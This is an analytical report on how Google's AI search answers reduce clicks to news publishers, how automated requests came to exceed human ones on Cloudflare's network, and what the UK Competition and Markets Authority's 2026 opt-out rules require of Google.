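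People clicked a source cited in the overview on 1 percent of visits, or roughly one in nine of the clicks on pages with an overview. In an article about their experiment, Agarwal and Sen similarly put citations in AI Overviews at about 8 percent of all clicks. The links inside AI answers bring some readers, but far too few to replace those who no longer click the search results below.

### Publishers' own figures

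The largest set of publishers' data comes from Chartbeat, whose software counts readers on thousands of websites. Page views from Google Search fell 34 percent between December 2024 and December 2025, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026). Those from Google Discover, the feed of suggested articles in Google's phone app, fell 15 percent. This comparison of two Decembers includes the effects of the news cycle, ranking changes and the growth of chatbots, as well as AI Overviews. The 34 percent fall is still larger than the experiment's results would suggest for AI Overviews alone, unless they hurt publishers much more than other websites.

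Other data show smaller losses. In 2025, Digiday reported figures that Digital Content Next, an American trade body for publishers, had collected from 19 of its members. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) gives the median fall as 10 percent. Britain's Professional Publishers Association told the CMA that many of its members' magazines had seen click-through rates drop by 10 to 25 percent in a year, even where their rankings were stable. The stable rankings make a change in Google's ranking a less likely cause.

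The most quoted figure comes from DMG Media, owner of the Daily Mail, which told the regulator that its click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89 percent in 2025, according to Abu-Fadel's *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (2026). That figure is a worst case, and a publisher can lose nearly all its clicks on certain queries but a much smaller share of its readers overall. Publishers also have a strong incentive to lead with their worst numbers when they write to a regulator.

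Changes in clicks vary widely between sites, even around the same launch. *Google AI Overviews Roll Out in France* (Gabe, 2026) presents Search Console data from French sites that Gabe considers the clearest evidence yet of the effect on clicks. One site went from about 750 clicks a day to 400 and another from 80 to 25, but two of the five sites he showed held steady, as Rijo notes in *AI Overviews cut a French site's daily clicks from 750 to 400* (2026). Gabe, who runs the consultancy GSQi, chose the examples, so they can illustrate what happens to a badly affected site but not how common such sites are.

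One site withdrew from Google's AI features to see what it would lose, according to Southern (2026) in *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*. It estimated that the features had supplied 21 percent of its clicks, though its ordinary listings may have gained some clicks after it withdrew. This is more than double the 8 percent in Agarwal and Sen's data, but it again comes from a single site. One difficulty with opting out is that Google can still write an AI Overview from other publishers' pages, and that answer keeps taking clicks from every site listed below it.

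There is less evidence about income than about visits. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* mentions Stereogum, a music site that lost 70 percent of its advertising revenue, and The Planet D, a travel blog that closed. Neither case has a comparison group, and small sites that depend on advertising had other problems in those years, including fewer readers from social networks.

### Estimates from rank trackers

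Companies that advise websites on search track large lists of queries, note which ones produce an AI answer, and compare click rates with and without one. They cover far more queries than any academic study but have much less control over other changes that could affect clicks.

Similarweb estimated that the share of Google news searches ending without a click rose from 56 percent to nearly 69 percent in the year after AI Overviews launched, Columbia Journalism Review reported in July 2025. The decline in clicks seems to have slowed since then. Seer Interactive's *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026) covers 5.47 million queries for 53 brands from January 2025 to February 2026. It found that click rates were levelling off in 2026, though the agency had expected them to keep falling. According to figures from the search-data company Semrush, cited by AdExchanger, the share of searches with an AI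 Overview that ended without a click fell from more than 45 percent in January 2025 to 38 percent in October.

People may be getting used to AI answers and exploring the links more. Alternatively, Google may have begun showing overviews on queries where people click more anyway, which would raise the average click rate without bringing readers back to the sites that had lost them. The brands in Seer's study may also have little in common with newspapers.

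### Google's reply

Liz Reid, who runs Google Search, told publishers in August 2025 that total clicks from Search to websites had stayed "relatively stable" over the past year. Reid wrote that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", meaning visits from which people don't quickly go back to the results. Someone who wants a quick fact may be satisfied with the AI answer, but according to Reid, people who do click are more interested in the page. Reid also said that people were searching more, a claim Google repeated in June 2026. Some sites were losing visits and others gaining, as people turned to forums, videos and podcasts.

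Reid gave no click counts to support this, and Pichai gave none in July 2026 beyond "billions of clicks" a week. Digiday reported that Reid also objected to outside traffic studies, saying they often relied on poor methods, isolated examples or losses that began before the AI features.

The last objection doesn't fit the news business very well. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) shows that news sites lost direct visits before May 2024, while their visits from search stayed broadly stable. The complaint about isolated examples is fair for some of the publishers' figures, but it doesn't apply to a randomised experiment that appeared eight months after Reid wrote.

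Agarwal and Sen also tested the claim about quality. They found no difference between people who saw AI Overviews and those who did not in how long they stayed on the sites they clicked through to, or in how often they left at once. If AI Overviews had removed mainly idle clicks, the remaining visits should have been longer. *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* (Southern, 2026) reports that an updated version of the experiment also found no difference in how often people returned to the search page.

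Google's point about extra searching is harder to dismiss. Participants who saw AI Overviews made an average of 98 searches in two weeks, compared with 93 for those who didn't. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the margin of error also allows for a real increase. Any extra searches did not make up for the lost clicks. On searches that called for an overview, people who saw it made about 16 clicks over the two weeks, compared with nearly 24 for people who didn't. However, a habit of searching more could take longer than two weeks to form, and an experiment of this length would miss it.

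People would have to search about 23 percent more than they would without AI Overviews to keep total clicks level despite a 19 percent loss. That is possible over a few years, and it could happen even with Chartbeat's 34 percent fall for publishers, because Google's total covers every website. Google's claim about better visits has the least support of its claims.

### What 1,000 searches are worth

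The experiment's click rates allow an estimate of the visits and money lost. The table gives visits per 1,000 searches in each case. Advertising income per visit varies widely, so the table assumes a round $20 per 1,000 visits, or two cents each.

| Searches and websites counted | Visits without AI Overviews | Visits with AI Overviews | Visits lost | Advertising income lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
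| Searches that produce an AI Overview, all websites | 610 | 380 | 230 (38%) | $4.60 |
| Searches of every kind, all websites | 640 | 520 | 120 (19%) | $2.40 |
| Searches with an AI Overview at the top, first-ranked site only | 230 | 120 | 110 (48%) | $2.20 |

The average loss of 19 percent would take about 190,000 visits a month from a site that would otherwise get 1 million from Google. At 2 cents a visit, that is $3,800 a month. A site that ranks first for questions Google can answer in a paragraph could lose nearly half its search income.

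The estimate leaves out readers who would have subscribed or come back later on their own, and these readers are worth more to many newspapers than the advertising. Clicks on ads in Google's own results did not change in the experiment, but there were too few to rule out a small effect.

### Pages crawled for each visitor sent

Publishers also compare the number of pages an AI company's crawlers fetch with the number of visits its services send back. The first number divided by the second is called the crawl-to-referral ratio. Cloudflare, which can see both kinds of traffic, put the ratio in June 2025 at about 14 for Google, 1,700 for OpenAI and 73,000 for Anthropic. At those ratios, publishers get roughly 71,000 visits from Google for every million pages it fetches, 590 from OpenAI and 14 from Anthropic.

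Those figures are a year and a half old, and traffic has changed since. Page views from ChatGPT more than tripled between December 2024 and December 2025 in Chartbeat's data, so OpenAI's ratio should have improved unless its crawling grew just as fast. Even so, all chatbots together supplied less than 1 percent of publishers' page views.

The ratio of pages crawled to visits sent makes Google look generous because it includes every visit from ordinary search. It doesn't measure how many visits AI Overviews send or take away. It also combines different kinds of fetching. *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (2026), a study of one website's logs, separates the pages that ChatGPT fetches for a user from those that OpenAI collects for its search index. Crawling for training is a third kind. A company can improve its ratio by crawling less, without sending publishers any more readers. Visits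 from phone apps often arrive without any record of their source, which makes the measured ratio worse than the true one.

Shi and colleagues used browsing records from American desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025 to measure how often people visited other websites after using Google or ChatGPT. People visited at least one outside site after 31.1 percent of Google queries but only 5.4 percent of ChatGPT sessions. Three-quarters of the households that used ChatGPT never followed a link from it during those ten months. Sites that depend on advertising also received a smaller share of ChatGPT's referrals than of Google's.

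Many people use ChatGPT for tasks that never involved a website, such as drafting a letter, so the damage to publishers depends on how many Google searches it replaces. About five months after households started using ChatGPT, they were making about 39 percent fewer conventional searches, but they had chosen when to start, and their needs may have been changing anyway. When OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without accounts in February 2025, Shi and colleagues found no overall drop in conventional searching among existing users who gained access. Only those who had searched little before cut back, by about 36 percent.

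## How automated traffic came to exceed human traffic

On 3 June 2026, the day the CMA imposed its rules on Google, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bots had overtaken people online "for the first time in the Internet's history". Prince put bots at 57.5 percent of requests for web pages and people at 42.5 percent, according to Tech Times' *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (2026). Cloudflare's own figures, however, show bots ahead as early as January 2025. Googlebot made less than 5 percent of page requests in 2025.

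### What Cloudflare counted

Prince's figures come from Radar, Cloudflare's public dashboard of internet traffic. The chart covers "HTTP requests distribution to HTML content" (Radar's wording, quoted in Affiverse, 2026). An HTTP request asks a server for a file. When someone opens a news article, the browser first requests the HTML file, which holds the text and layout, and then requests the photos, fonts and scripts separately. The chart counts only the HTML requests, or roughly one for each page opened.

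Radar can also show requests of every kind, and people still make most of them. Bots made 34.8 percent of all requests in June and 35.5 percent from July to September, according to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026). The two counts can both be right because a browser fetches everything it needs to display a page, while a crawler that collects text may take only the HTML. For the June figures for HTML and for all requests to both hold, people must generate about two and a half times as many requests per HTML page as bots do.

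Press coverage often confused the two measures. FlowingData (2026) set the new figure beside a bot share of 30 percent from nine months earlier. Unlike the new figure, the 30 percent was a share of all requests, so the comparison wrongly suggested that the share had nearly doubled. SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026) attributed the whole bot share to AI agents, although it includes all automated programs.

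The automated share also changes from day to day. Around the time of the announcement it had reached 62 percent within a week, according to TechSpot's *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet* (2026), and Hello Partner (2026) recorded 57.2 percent on 8 June. In August Cloudflare still reported that people made fewer than half of page requests.

### Telling bots from people

A website can't directly observe whether a person made a request. It has to infer this from the name the software reports (its user agent), the network address the request came from, and the pattern of requests over time. Some crawlers are easy to identify. Cloudflare lists a bot as "verified" once it has confirmed the bot's identity from its address or a cryptographic signature (Cloudflare, 2025).

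Cloudflare has to judge other traffic from indirect evidence, so Radar's data uses the labels "likely human" and "likely automated". Prince called the classification "a bit messy". An AI agent that operates an ordinary browser can look much like a person, and some people browse in ways that look automated.

A change in the method can therefore look like a change in traffic. On 24 September, the bot share of all requests rose by about two percentage points in a day, with jumps in the United States, Germany and Singapore on the same date. TechnologyChecker thinks Cloudflare probably changed what it classifies as automated, which is more plausible than a simultaneous surge of bots in three unrelated countries.

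More than 20 percent of the web uses Cloudflare's network, including 36 percent of the most visited websites, according to Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear in *Content Independence Day, one year on*. This sample is very large but not random, since sites that have trouble with bots have more reason to sign up. Cloudflare's figures also leave out most of the time people spend on services such as YouTube and Instagram, whose owners run their own networks.

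### Bots were already ahead in 2025

At the start of 2025, non-AI bots made half of all HTML requests on Cloudflare's network, seven percentage points more than people. Over the whole year, people averaged 43.5 percent of requests, non-AI bots 47.9 percent, Googlebot 4.5 percent and other AI bots 4.2 percent, according to PPC Land's report on Cloudflare's data. Bots made 56.6 percent of requests in total, only 0.9 percentage points less than the 57.5 percent that Prince announced as a first.

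The bot share may have been higher a year before the announcement. In the first days of June 2025, non-AI bots were 25 points ahead of people, so people made at most 37.5 percent of page requests. By 2 December the human share had risen to 47 percent. Prince may have seen the bots' lead grow again in 2026 after it had narrowed. Radar's live chart may also classify requests somewhat differently from the annual review, so the two may not be exactly comparable.

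The bot share of all requests is better evidence of growth. It rose from 30.1 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to 35.5 percent a year later. More automated systems may now be loading whole pages, as an agent with a browser does, or Cloudflare may have become better at detecting them.

Prince attributed the crossover to AI agents, but Cloudflare's published data gives this little support. Excluding Googlebot, the AI bots Cloudflare identified made only about one in 24 page requests in 2025. flyingpenguin's *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump* objects that agents are a tiny category and that Prince presented a count of HTML requests as a fact about the whole internet. The second objection is right, but the first is weaker than it looks because agents that don't identify themselves would be counted as non-AI bots or humans.

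Rynne Whitnah, a technical lead at IBM, took a similar but milder view in the company's *The web's top user?*, saying that bots had "outnumbered humans on the internet for quite a long time". Whitnah was referring to search indexing and scraping, which long predate AI agents.

### One shopper and many requests

According to Tech Times, a person shopping for a camera might open five browser tabs, while an AI agent given the same task can go through thousands of pages. Automated traffic can exceed human traffic even if agents visit far fewer pages than that.

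Bots can make most page requests even when few people use them, because an agent may open many more pages than a person would. Suppose 100 people want a camera. Ninety look for themselves and open five pages each, which makes 450 page requests. The other ten each ask an agent one question. Sandi Besen, a research engineer at IBM, says one question to a research agent can set off about 20 searches. If the agent opens three pages from each search, the ten questions produce 600 page requests. Bots would then account for 57 percent of the 1,050 requests, about the share Prince announced.

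The difference in reading time is even larger. If the ninety people spend a minute on each page, they read for seven and a half hours in total. The ten people who asked agents read ten answers and none of the 600 pages the agents loaded.

Some automated requests have no human reader. Galilee, Papper and Galloni, in *Building an open Agentic Internet*, report that well-behaved bots make billions of requests for pages that have not changed since the last visit. They also point out that an agent usually acts for a paying customer, whom a site may not want to turn away. A camera shop can make a sale through an agent, but a newspaper that relies on advertising earns nothing from the agent's visit unless the person later comes to the site.

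### Companies that reported a crossover earlier

Imperva, a security company owned by the French defence group Thales, put automated traffic at 51 percent for 2024 and, according to Shadow AI Watch, 53 percent for 2025. An executive at HUMAN Security, which sells protection against online fraud, told the trade publication MediaPost that about half of the traffic the company sees comes from machines (*Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster*, 2026).

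| Measured by | Period | Requests or traffic counted | Automated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperva | 2024 | Traffic to the applications it protects | 51% |
| Imperva | 2025 | Traffic to its customers | 53% |
| HUMAN Security | Reported in 2026 | Traffic to its customers | about 50% |
| Cloudflare | 2025 average | Requests for HTML pages | 56.6% |
| Cloudflare | Early June 2026 | Requests for HTML pages | 57.5% |
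| Cloudflare | July–September 2025 | All requests | 30.1% |
| Cloudflare | July–September 2026 | All requests | 35.5% |

Imperva and HUMAN report higher figures than Cloudflare's count of all requests partly because they protect login pages, checkouts and the interfaces through which programs exchange data. These attract people who want to test stolen passwords or card numbers. TechnologyChecker adds that the two companies define automation more broadly. Their figures are close to Cloudflare's page count, but this is partly a coincidence because the figures measure different things.

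### Where the 7,851 percent figure comes from

*The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (HUMAN Security, 2026) found that traffic from AI agents grew 7,851 percent from 2024 to 2025 across a subset of the company's customers. Many articles about the crossover mention this figure, which *Bots Now Outnumber Humans Online. Here's What That Means* (Mitchell, 2026) wrongly credits to Cloudflare.

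Agent traffic grew by 7,851 percent, to nearly 80 times its level the year before. It grew from what the report calls "a very low base", since several of the main products had only just appeared. Even after this growth, agents accounted for 1.7 percent of the traffic that HUMAN classed as AI-driven in December 2025. Training crawlers made up 74 percent, and scrapers that fetch current information for AI products made up 24 percent.

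The same report's figures for overall traffic are much less dramatic. Automated traffic grew 23.5 percent in 2025, and human traffic grew 3.1 percent.

### What the automated requests are for

Non-AI bots made nearly half of all page requests in Cloudflare's 2025 figures, more than any other group, but Cloudflare reveals the least about them. They include search crawlers other than Googlebot, tools that check how sites rank and programs that copy prices, along with a good deal of fraud and security scanning. HUMAN's report gives some idea of the hostile traffic. For its typical customer, nearly one in five visits in 2025 was a scraping attempt, almost double the 2022 rate. HUMAN also flagged an average of 402,000 attempts per organisation to take over accounts after login.

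Among the bots that Cloudflare sorts into categories, search crawlers made 26 percent of requests in the third quarter of 2026, down from 33 percent a year earlier, according to TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026). AI crawlers, AI search bots and AI assistants together made 32 percent.

Cloudflare also divides AI crawling by purpose. In the same quarter, training accounted for 47.6 percent, search for 8.3 percent and fetching pages to answer users' questions for 3.7 percent. Another 38.9 percent came from mixed-use crawlers such as Googlebot, which collect pages for both a search index and AI training. When Cloudflare relabelled some search crawling as training in September, training's share for August rose from 40 to 48 percent, although the crawling itself had not changed.

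Googlebot's share depends heavily on what one compares it with:

- 4.5 percent of all requests for HTML pages in 2025, with a peak of 11 percent in late April
- 13.5 percent of requests from verified bots in September 2026, compared with more than 28 percent over 2025
- 23.8 percent of requests from AI bots in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 41.9 percent a year earlier

Googlebot has lost share largely because other companies crawl more. Google has not reduced its own crawling, according to TechnologyChecker. Based on the 2025 figures, Googlebot made about 8 percent of automated page requests, so automated requests would have exceeded human ones that year even without it.

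HUMAN's ranking of AI traffic puts Google at 1.4 percent. The only Google crawler among the leading names in that ranking collects pages for customers of Google's cloud service, but Cloudflare counts Googlebot as an AI crawler. Google is therefore either a leading AI crawler or a very small one, depending on how the analyst classifies Googlebot. A company with separate crawlers for search and training would look much the same in both rankings.

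### Crawlers under false names

In August 2026 Slobodan Manić, a consultant who runs the website No Hacks, checked which AI crawlers had visited it in the previous 24 hours. Cloudflare's dashboard showed about 3,000 requests, he writes in Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare* (2026). CCBot, the crawler of the non-profit web archive Common Crawl, made by far the most, with 1,510. Googlebot made 245, although anyone can write "Googlebot" in the user-agent line of a request.

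But the supposed CCBot had made almost no requests for Manić's articles. It had requested private login keys, cloud credentials and files named .env, where developers often keep passwords. Common Crawl has no use for any of these. The visitor was almost certainly a credential scanner, a program that tries the same list of sensitive files on one site after another. Manić couldn't use the sender's address to prove this, because the site's Cloudflare plan didn't reveal it. Cloudflare's security log had recorded nothing, because the requests hadn't broken any rule Manić had set, so a probable attack appeared only as AI crawling.

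In a larger case, GreyNoise (2026), a company that monitors internet scanning, recorded scanners at 824 addresses using the names of six AI crawlers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity between 28 July and 23 August. None of the addresses appeared on the lists that these companies publish for their crawlers. The scanners never requested robots.txt under those names, and they requested passwords and keys. One of the names, Google-Extended, was used in 263,849 sessions. All of these must have been false, because no real crawler uses that name.

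The extent of such impersonation varies widely. Search Engine Journal reports that on one new website, only 107 of 799 requests identified as Googlebot came from Google's addresses. HUMAN Security studied 16 AI crawlers over two weeks and found that 5.7 percent of the traffic used a false name. A new site gets few visits from the real Googlebot, so impostors make up a larger share of its Googlebot traffic than they would at an established newspaper.

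A publisher measuring how much Google crawls its site should therefore check the IP addresses requests come from before counting them. For the same reason, Cloudflare's figures for verified bots are safer to use than a site's raw logs.

### The forecast of 1,000 to 1

On Cloudflare's earnings call in August, its finance chief, Thomas Seifert, said that if current trends continued, non-human traffic could be "as much as 1,000 times as much as human traffic" in five years, making people "a rounding error on the internet". He also admitted to having "called it wrong at every point along the way", according to TechRadar's *Cloudflare chief says humans will soon be 'a rounding error'*.

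The trends so far are far from this. Bots now make about 1.35 page requests for each one a person makes. The table shows what that ratio would be in five years at different growth rates.

| Yearly growth in bot requests per human request | Where the rate comes from | Bot requests per human request after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Automated and human traffic in HUMAN's 2025 data | 3.3 |
| 28% | Cloudflare's count of all requests, third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 4.6 |
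| 187% | HUMAN's AI-driven traffic in 2025, applied to all bots, with human traffic level | about 260 |
| 275% | The rate needed for Seifert's forecast | 1,000 |

Even if all automated traffic grew as fast as AI traffic did in 2025, it would fall well short of Seifert's prediction. Seifert could still be right if agents come to make up most of the total and keep multiplying, but that would be a new trend. Every request also costs someone money, so agents' owners have a reason to avoid needless ones, such as repeated visits to unchanged pages.

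Manić argues that Cloudflare's record supports the forecast, because its earlier errors were underestimates. But Cloudflare's own data shows that bots were already ahead when Prince predicted the crossover for 2027, so that error is weak evidence of how fast bot traffic is growing. Cloudflare also has an interest in reporting high bot traffic because, as Manić notes, it both measures the traffic and sells the means to block bots and charge them.

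### Google's part in the crossover

Googlebot makes a small part of the automated requests, and its share of verified bot traffic has been falling. So the fact that automated traffic now exceeds human traffic doesn't show that Google is taking more of publishers' work.

Request counts are a poor measure of what publishers object to. An assistant that fetches an article for each question adds a request every time, but Google answers from its stored copy. Google's AI use of articles could therefore grow tenfold with hardly any change in bot traffic, so publishers can't conclude from low traffic that Google is using their work sparingly.

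Human traffic grew in HUMAN's 2025 data even as its share of the total fell, so a bot majority does not mean that people are abandoning websites. Weiss and colleagues report that human traffic dropped by up to 40 percent in some heavily crawled categories, but this could have many causes. The experiment that hid AI Overviews is much better evidence of how Google's answers affect visits to publishers' sites.

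Automated traffic costs publishers money because they pay for servers and bandwidth whether or not a person reads the page. At the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, bots accounted for about 35 percent of page views but 65 percent of the most expensive traffic, Tech Times reports. Bots tend to request old or obscure pages that the servers don't keep cached. But most of these costs come from bots other than Googlebot, which a publisher can block without losing its place in Google's search results.

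## The opt-out that the UK regulator required

Publishers can block most bots without losing readers, but for years they had no comparable way to keep their work out of Google's AI answers. On 3 June 2026 the CMA ordered Google to provide one. According to Digiday's *Google's AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can't safely use*, this was the first time a major regulator had forced Google to give publishers a formal say in how its AI search features use their work.

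Google has since added a setting to Search Console that does part of what the CMA requires, and site owners worldwide can use it. Few publishers seem to have used it. Many were waiting to learn how many readers the AI answers send them, and Google began releasing those figures only on 1 December. Publishers also can't yet withdraw individual articles.

### A rule for one company

The CMA's power comes from the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Under the Act, the regulator can decide that a large technology company has "strategic market status" in a digital activity, which means roughly that its market power there is substantial and likely to last. It can then write rules, called conduct requirements, for that company alone. The CMA has to show that each rule is proportionate and serves one of the Act's aims, such as fair dealing, but it doesn't have to prove that the company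 broke the law, as it would in an ordinary competition case.

In June 2025, the CMA published a list of measures it might take (CMA, *Google's general search and search advertising services*). It gave Google strategic market status in general search on 10 October that year. The rule for publishers was one of several it proposed on 28 January 2026. Another would make Google offer a choice of search engines in its Chrome browser (Kennedys, *The UK digital markets regime in action*).

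The Act also limits the kinds of rules the CMA may make. For the publishers' controls, the CMA relied on a power to stop a company from "requiring or incentivising" people to use one of its products alongside another. It treats Google Search as one product and Google's generative AI as the other. This is close to the publishers' complaint that Google has tied the two together.

If Google breaks the requirement, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can order it to comply and fine it up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. The CMA has also published notes on what it expects, but Google may take a different approach if it can show that it also complies. The requirement runs until 10 October 2030 unless the CMA changes or revokes it.

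### What changed between January and June

In January the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) proposed letting publishers opt their pages out of grounding for the AI answers in Search, and out of both training and grounding for Google's other AI products. The proposal did not let them opt out of training for the AI in Search. According to the CMA's decision, DMG Media, the Financial Times and others objected that Google could get around an opt-out by fine-tuning its search models on the same articles.

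Google replied that fine-tuning had nothing to do with the loss of visits, the harm that worried the CMA. It added that the same models can help rank ordinary results, so it might judge a site's pages less accurately if it couldn't fine-tune on them. The CMA thought Google could manage this risk because it already had a very large index and could pay for content if too many publishers refused. The final requirement covers all training, inside and outside Search.

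The CMA also strengthened the duty to offer control over individual pages by moving it from the notes into the binding text. Google had argued that such a control would force it to crawl pages repeatedly to keep up with publishers' choices. The regulator saw no evidence for this and pointed out that Google already lets publishers control other things page by page. Google then said it could build the control but needed nine months.

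Google got its way on other points. The January proposal would have required it to credit sources that made a "significant contribution" to an answer. Google said this could mean showing dozens of links, some of them irrelevant or unreliable, and the CMA dropped the phrase. The CMA also dropped a demand for figures on how often the AI answers are accurate, because Google's competitors wouldn't have to publish theirs.

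### What Google has to do

The duties to provide controls, data and attribution cover only AI output shown in the UK, but publishers anywhere in the world can benefit from them. The CMA wanted foreign sites to have the same options as British ones because a British newspaper that opted out might otherwise lose readers to foreign competitors that could not.

Google must not penalise a site for opting out, for example by ranking it lower in ordinary results or removing its snippets. This ban also applies outside the UK, since publishers might otherwise fear that Google would retaliate in other countries. It will be hard to enforce. The notes forbid ranking signals and display changes meant to disadvantage sites that opt out, but they allow for indirect effects that opting out may have on rankings and that Google can't control. Google also changes its rankings regularly, so a site that slips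 after opting out will struggle to find out why.

Google may, however, reward sites that do not opt out. The notes allow it to promote the benefits of appearing in AI answers and to negotiate with a publisher over the use of the controls, so in principle it could pay a newspaper to remain included.

The attribution duty is looser. Google must take "reasonable steps" to credit its sources clearly and accurately and to give people a clear way to reach them. Many publishers wanted a minimum standard or a requirement for prominent credit, but the CMA left the design to Google, which may weigh attribution against the user's experience, the look of the page and the variety of sources. Google must also explain how it picks the sources it credits and what it does about factual errors.

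The data should show each publisher how often its content appears in AI answers, how many clicks follow, and what share of appearances lead to a click. Google must also give publishers a way to recognise visitors arriving from AI answers. A newspaper could then test Google's claim about "quality clicks" by checking whether these readers stay longer or subscribe more often than others.

The CMA turned down several of the publishers' requests. Some publishers wanted Google to ask permission before using a page in AI, but the CMA kept to an opt-out and left copyright to the government. Others wanted a complaints procedure for wrong attributions, which the CMA thought too onerous for a company whose index covers several billion websites. It also declined to order Google to run separate crawlers for search and AI.

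Google must report to the CMA every six months in the first year, then once a year if the regulator is satisfied. The CMA's *Publisher CR Compliance Reporting Notice* requires Google to explain how it has assessed its own compliance. Several publishers had asked for an independent audit at the start. The CMA decided against this but can commission an audit later if it has doubts.

### The setting in Search Console

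Google first said it was exploring an opt-out on the day the CMA published its proposal, and began testing one on the day the CMA imposed the requirement. This timing strongly suggests that the regulator influenced Google. PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle* (2026) says that the requirement compelled Google to build the opt-out. When Google said it was exploring the opt-out, it warned that new controls needed to "avoid breaking Search" and had to be simple for site owners.

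The opt-out is a single switch in Search Console that covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI Overviews that appear in Google Discover. To use Search Console, an owner first has to prove to Google that the site is theirs, for instance by placing a file on it.

If a site's owner opts out, Google stops using the site to ground these answers and stops linking to it in them. The site therefore gets no clicks or impressions (times Google shows someone a link to it) from these answers, as Google said in its June announcement. The site remains in ordinary search results.

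Google announced that the switch would apply to a whole site, so a newspaper can't use it to hold back one investigation and leave in everything else. Control by directory, a section of a site such as all its recipes, was due on 3 December 2026. Google may be able to meet this requirement without building much, because Search Console has long let owners register a directory as if it were a separate site. Control over individual pages is due by 3 March 2027.

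The CMA has no power to require the switch outside the UK. But before Google released it worldwide, the regulator pointed out that a broader rollout might save Google the cost of running a separate system for the UK.

### How far Google had got by early December

Most of the duties took effect on 3 December. The table compares each one with what Google had announced by then. The last column is an estimate, because the CMA had only just begun enforcing the requirement and had not yet given a verdict.

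| Duty | Deadline | What Google had announced | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let publishers refuse grounding in Search's AI features, by directory | 3 December 2026 | A switch for whole sites | Partly met |
| Let them refuse it page by page | 3 March 2027 | That it can build this | Pending |
| Let them refuse training and fine-tuning for Search's AI features | 3 December 2026 | Google-Extended | Met, if Google applies it as promised |
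| Let them refuse training and grounding for Gemini and other AI products | 3 December 2026 | Google-Extended | Met |
| Not penalise sites that opt out | 3 December 2026 | That the switch is not a ranking signal | Met, on Google's word |
| Supply impressions, clicks and click-through rates | 3 December 2026 | Impressions from June, the rest from 1 December | Met where the rollout has arrived |
| Let publishers recognise visitors from AI answers | 3 December 2026 | Apparently nothing yet | Pending |
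| Credit sources clearly and accurately | 3 December 2026 | More links and website previews in the answers | Partly met |
| Explain how it uses and credits content | 3 December 2026 | Help pages and new documents | Partly met |

The new documents cover how AI search picks pages. Southern (2026) reports in *Google Reveals AI Click Data & How It Picks Sources* that they appeared in the week of the deadline. The CMA expects more, including an explanation of how Google checks its attributions and what a publisher can do about a wrong one.

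Attribution is the hardest duty to assess, because Google was already adding links to its AI answers before the requirement took effect, and the "reasonable steps" test sets no minimum number. The CMA has said it may look at how many links the answers contain and how often they appear.

### Six months without click data

When Google launched the opt-out in June, it also gave some UK sites a report on their appearances in AI answers. The report listed impressions, the pages that appeared and the countries where people saw them, but not clicks. A publisher could therefore learn that Google had shown its links a million times in a month and still not know whether it would lose 50,000 visits or 500 by opting out. *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out* (Southern, 2026) raised this objection within days of the launch.

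Impressions also don't capture every use of an article. Google's *Generative AI performance report (Search)* counts the links that people were shown. It leaves out answers that draw on an article without linking to it, which is the use publishers most object to. A companion report covers Discover and counts a link only when someone scrolls it into view.

Publishers put off their decision. Abu-Fadel reported in November that Chris Dicker, chief executive of the company that owns the product-review site Trusted Reviews, said "everyone is holding off." Dicker expected the click data to arrive just before Black Friday, when publishers that earn money from shopping articles would be reluctant to experiment. *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline* (Southern, 2026) reported that Google still had nothing to announce on 2 November.

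Google released the data on 1 December, four days after Black Friday and two days before the deadline, and Loew (2026) announced it in *Build your audience and measure performance with new Search updates*. Sites worldwide, not just in the UK, are getting clicks and click-through rates. Google is also adding "query groups", which sort the searches in which a site appeared by topic. Schwartz (2026) explains in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* that Google won't list individual searches because many are so unusual that they might identify the person who typed them.

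Some publishers may never see the reports. Google's John Mueller said during the earlier rollout that they appear only if a site has enough data to display, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report Expands To More*. This could cause a dispute because the CMA counts even the smallest blog as a publisher, though a site with hardly any AI impressions also has little to lose by opting out.

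### What the first figures show

When it released the data, Google said that 50 percent of sites that get AI impressions every day have a higher click-through rate in the AI features than in Search overall. Google presented this as good news, but the other half do no better in the AI features, and many presumably do worse. Each site also counts equally in the figure, whether it is a small hobby site or a national newspaper.

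The comparison also makes AI answers look better than they should. A site's overall click rate includes its appearances far down a results page, where hardly anyone clicks, while an AI answer usually cites a handful of sources near the top. A site could have a higher click rate in AI answers than its average and still get fewer visits than if Google had shown no AI answer, a loss that Google's reports can't measure.

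Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data*, checked the new reports for several publishers' sites on the day the reports appeared. Google's claim did not hold for most of these sites. AI features in Search supplied a noticeable minority of clicks on the typical site, usually at a lower click-through rate than the site's average. Between the two periods compared, AI impressions rose on every site, while click-through rates fell on most. Wilson-Beales advises publishers and doesn't claim that the sites are representative of the web, so the analysis can't refute Google's figure, but it suggests that news publishers may fall mainly in the half that fares worse.

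The gap was wider in Discover. On most of the sites, AI features made up a large part of what people saw there but a much smaller part of the clicks. People may be getting what they need from the summary. Google may also be adding summaries mainly to stories that few people would have opened anyway.

Recent articles had a higher AI click-through rate than old ones on the two sites where Wilson-Beales compared them. New articles also did better in the sites' overall search figures, so the difference may not be specific to AI. Old articles still brought in a useful share of the AI clicks, so a publisher considering the opt-out should consider the effect on its archive as well as its news.

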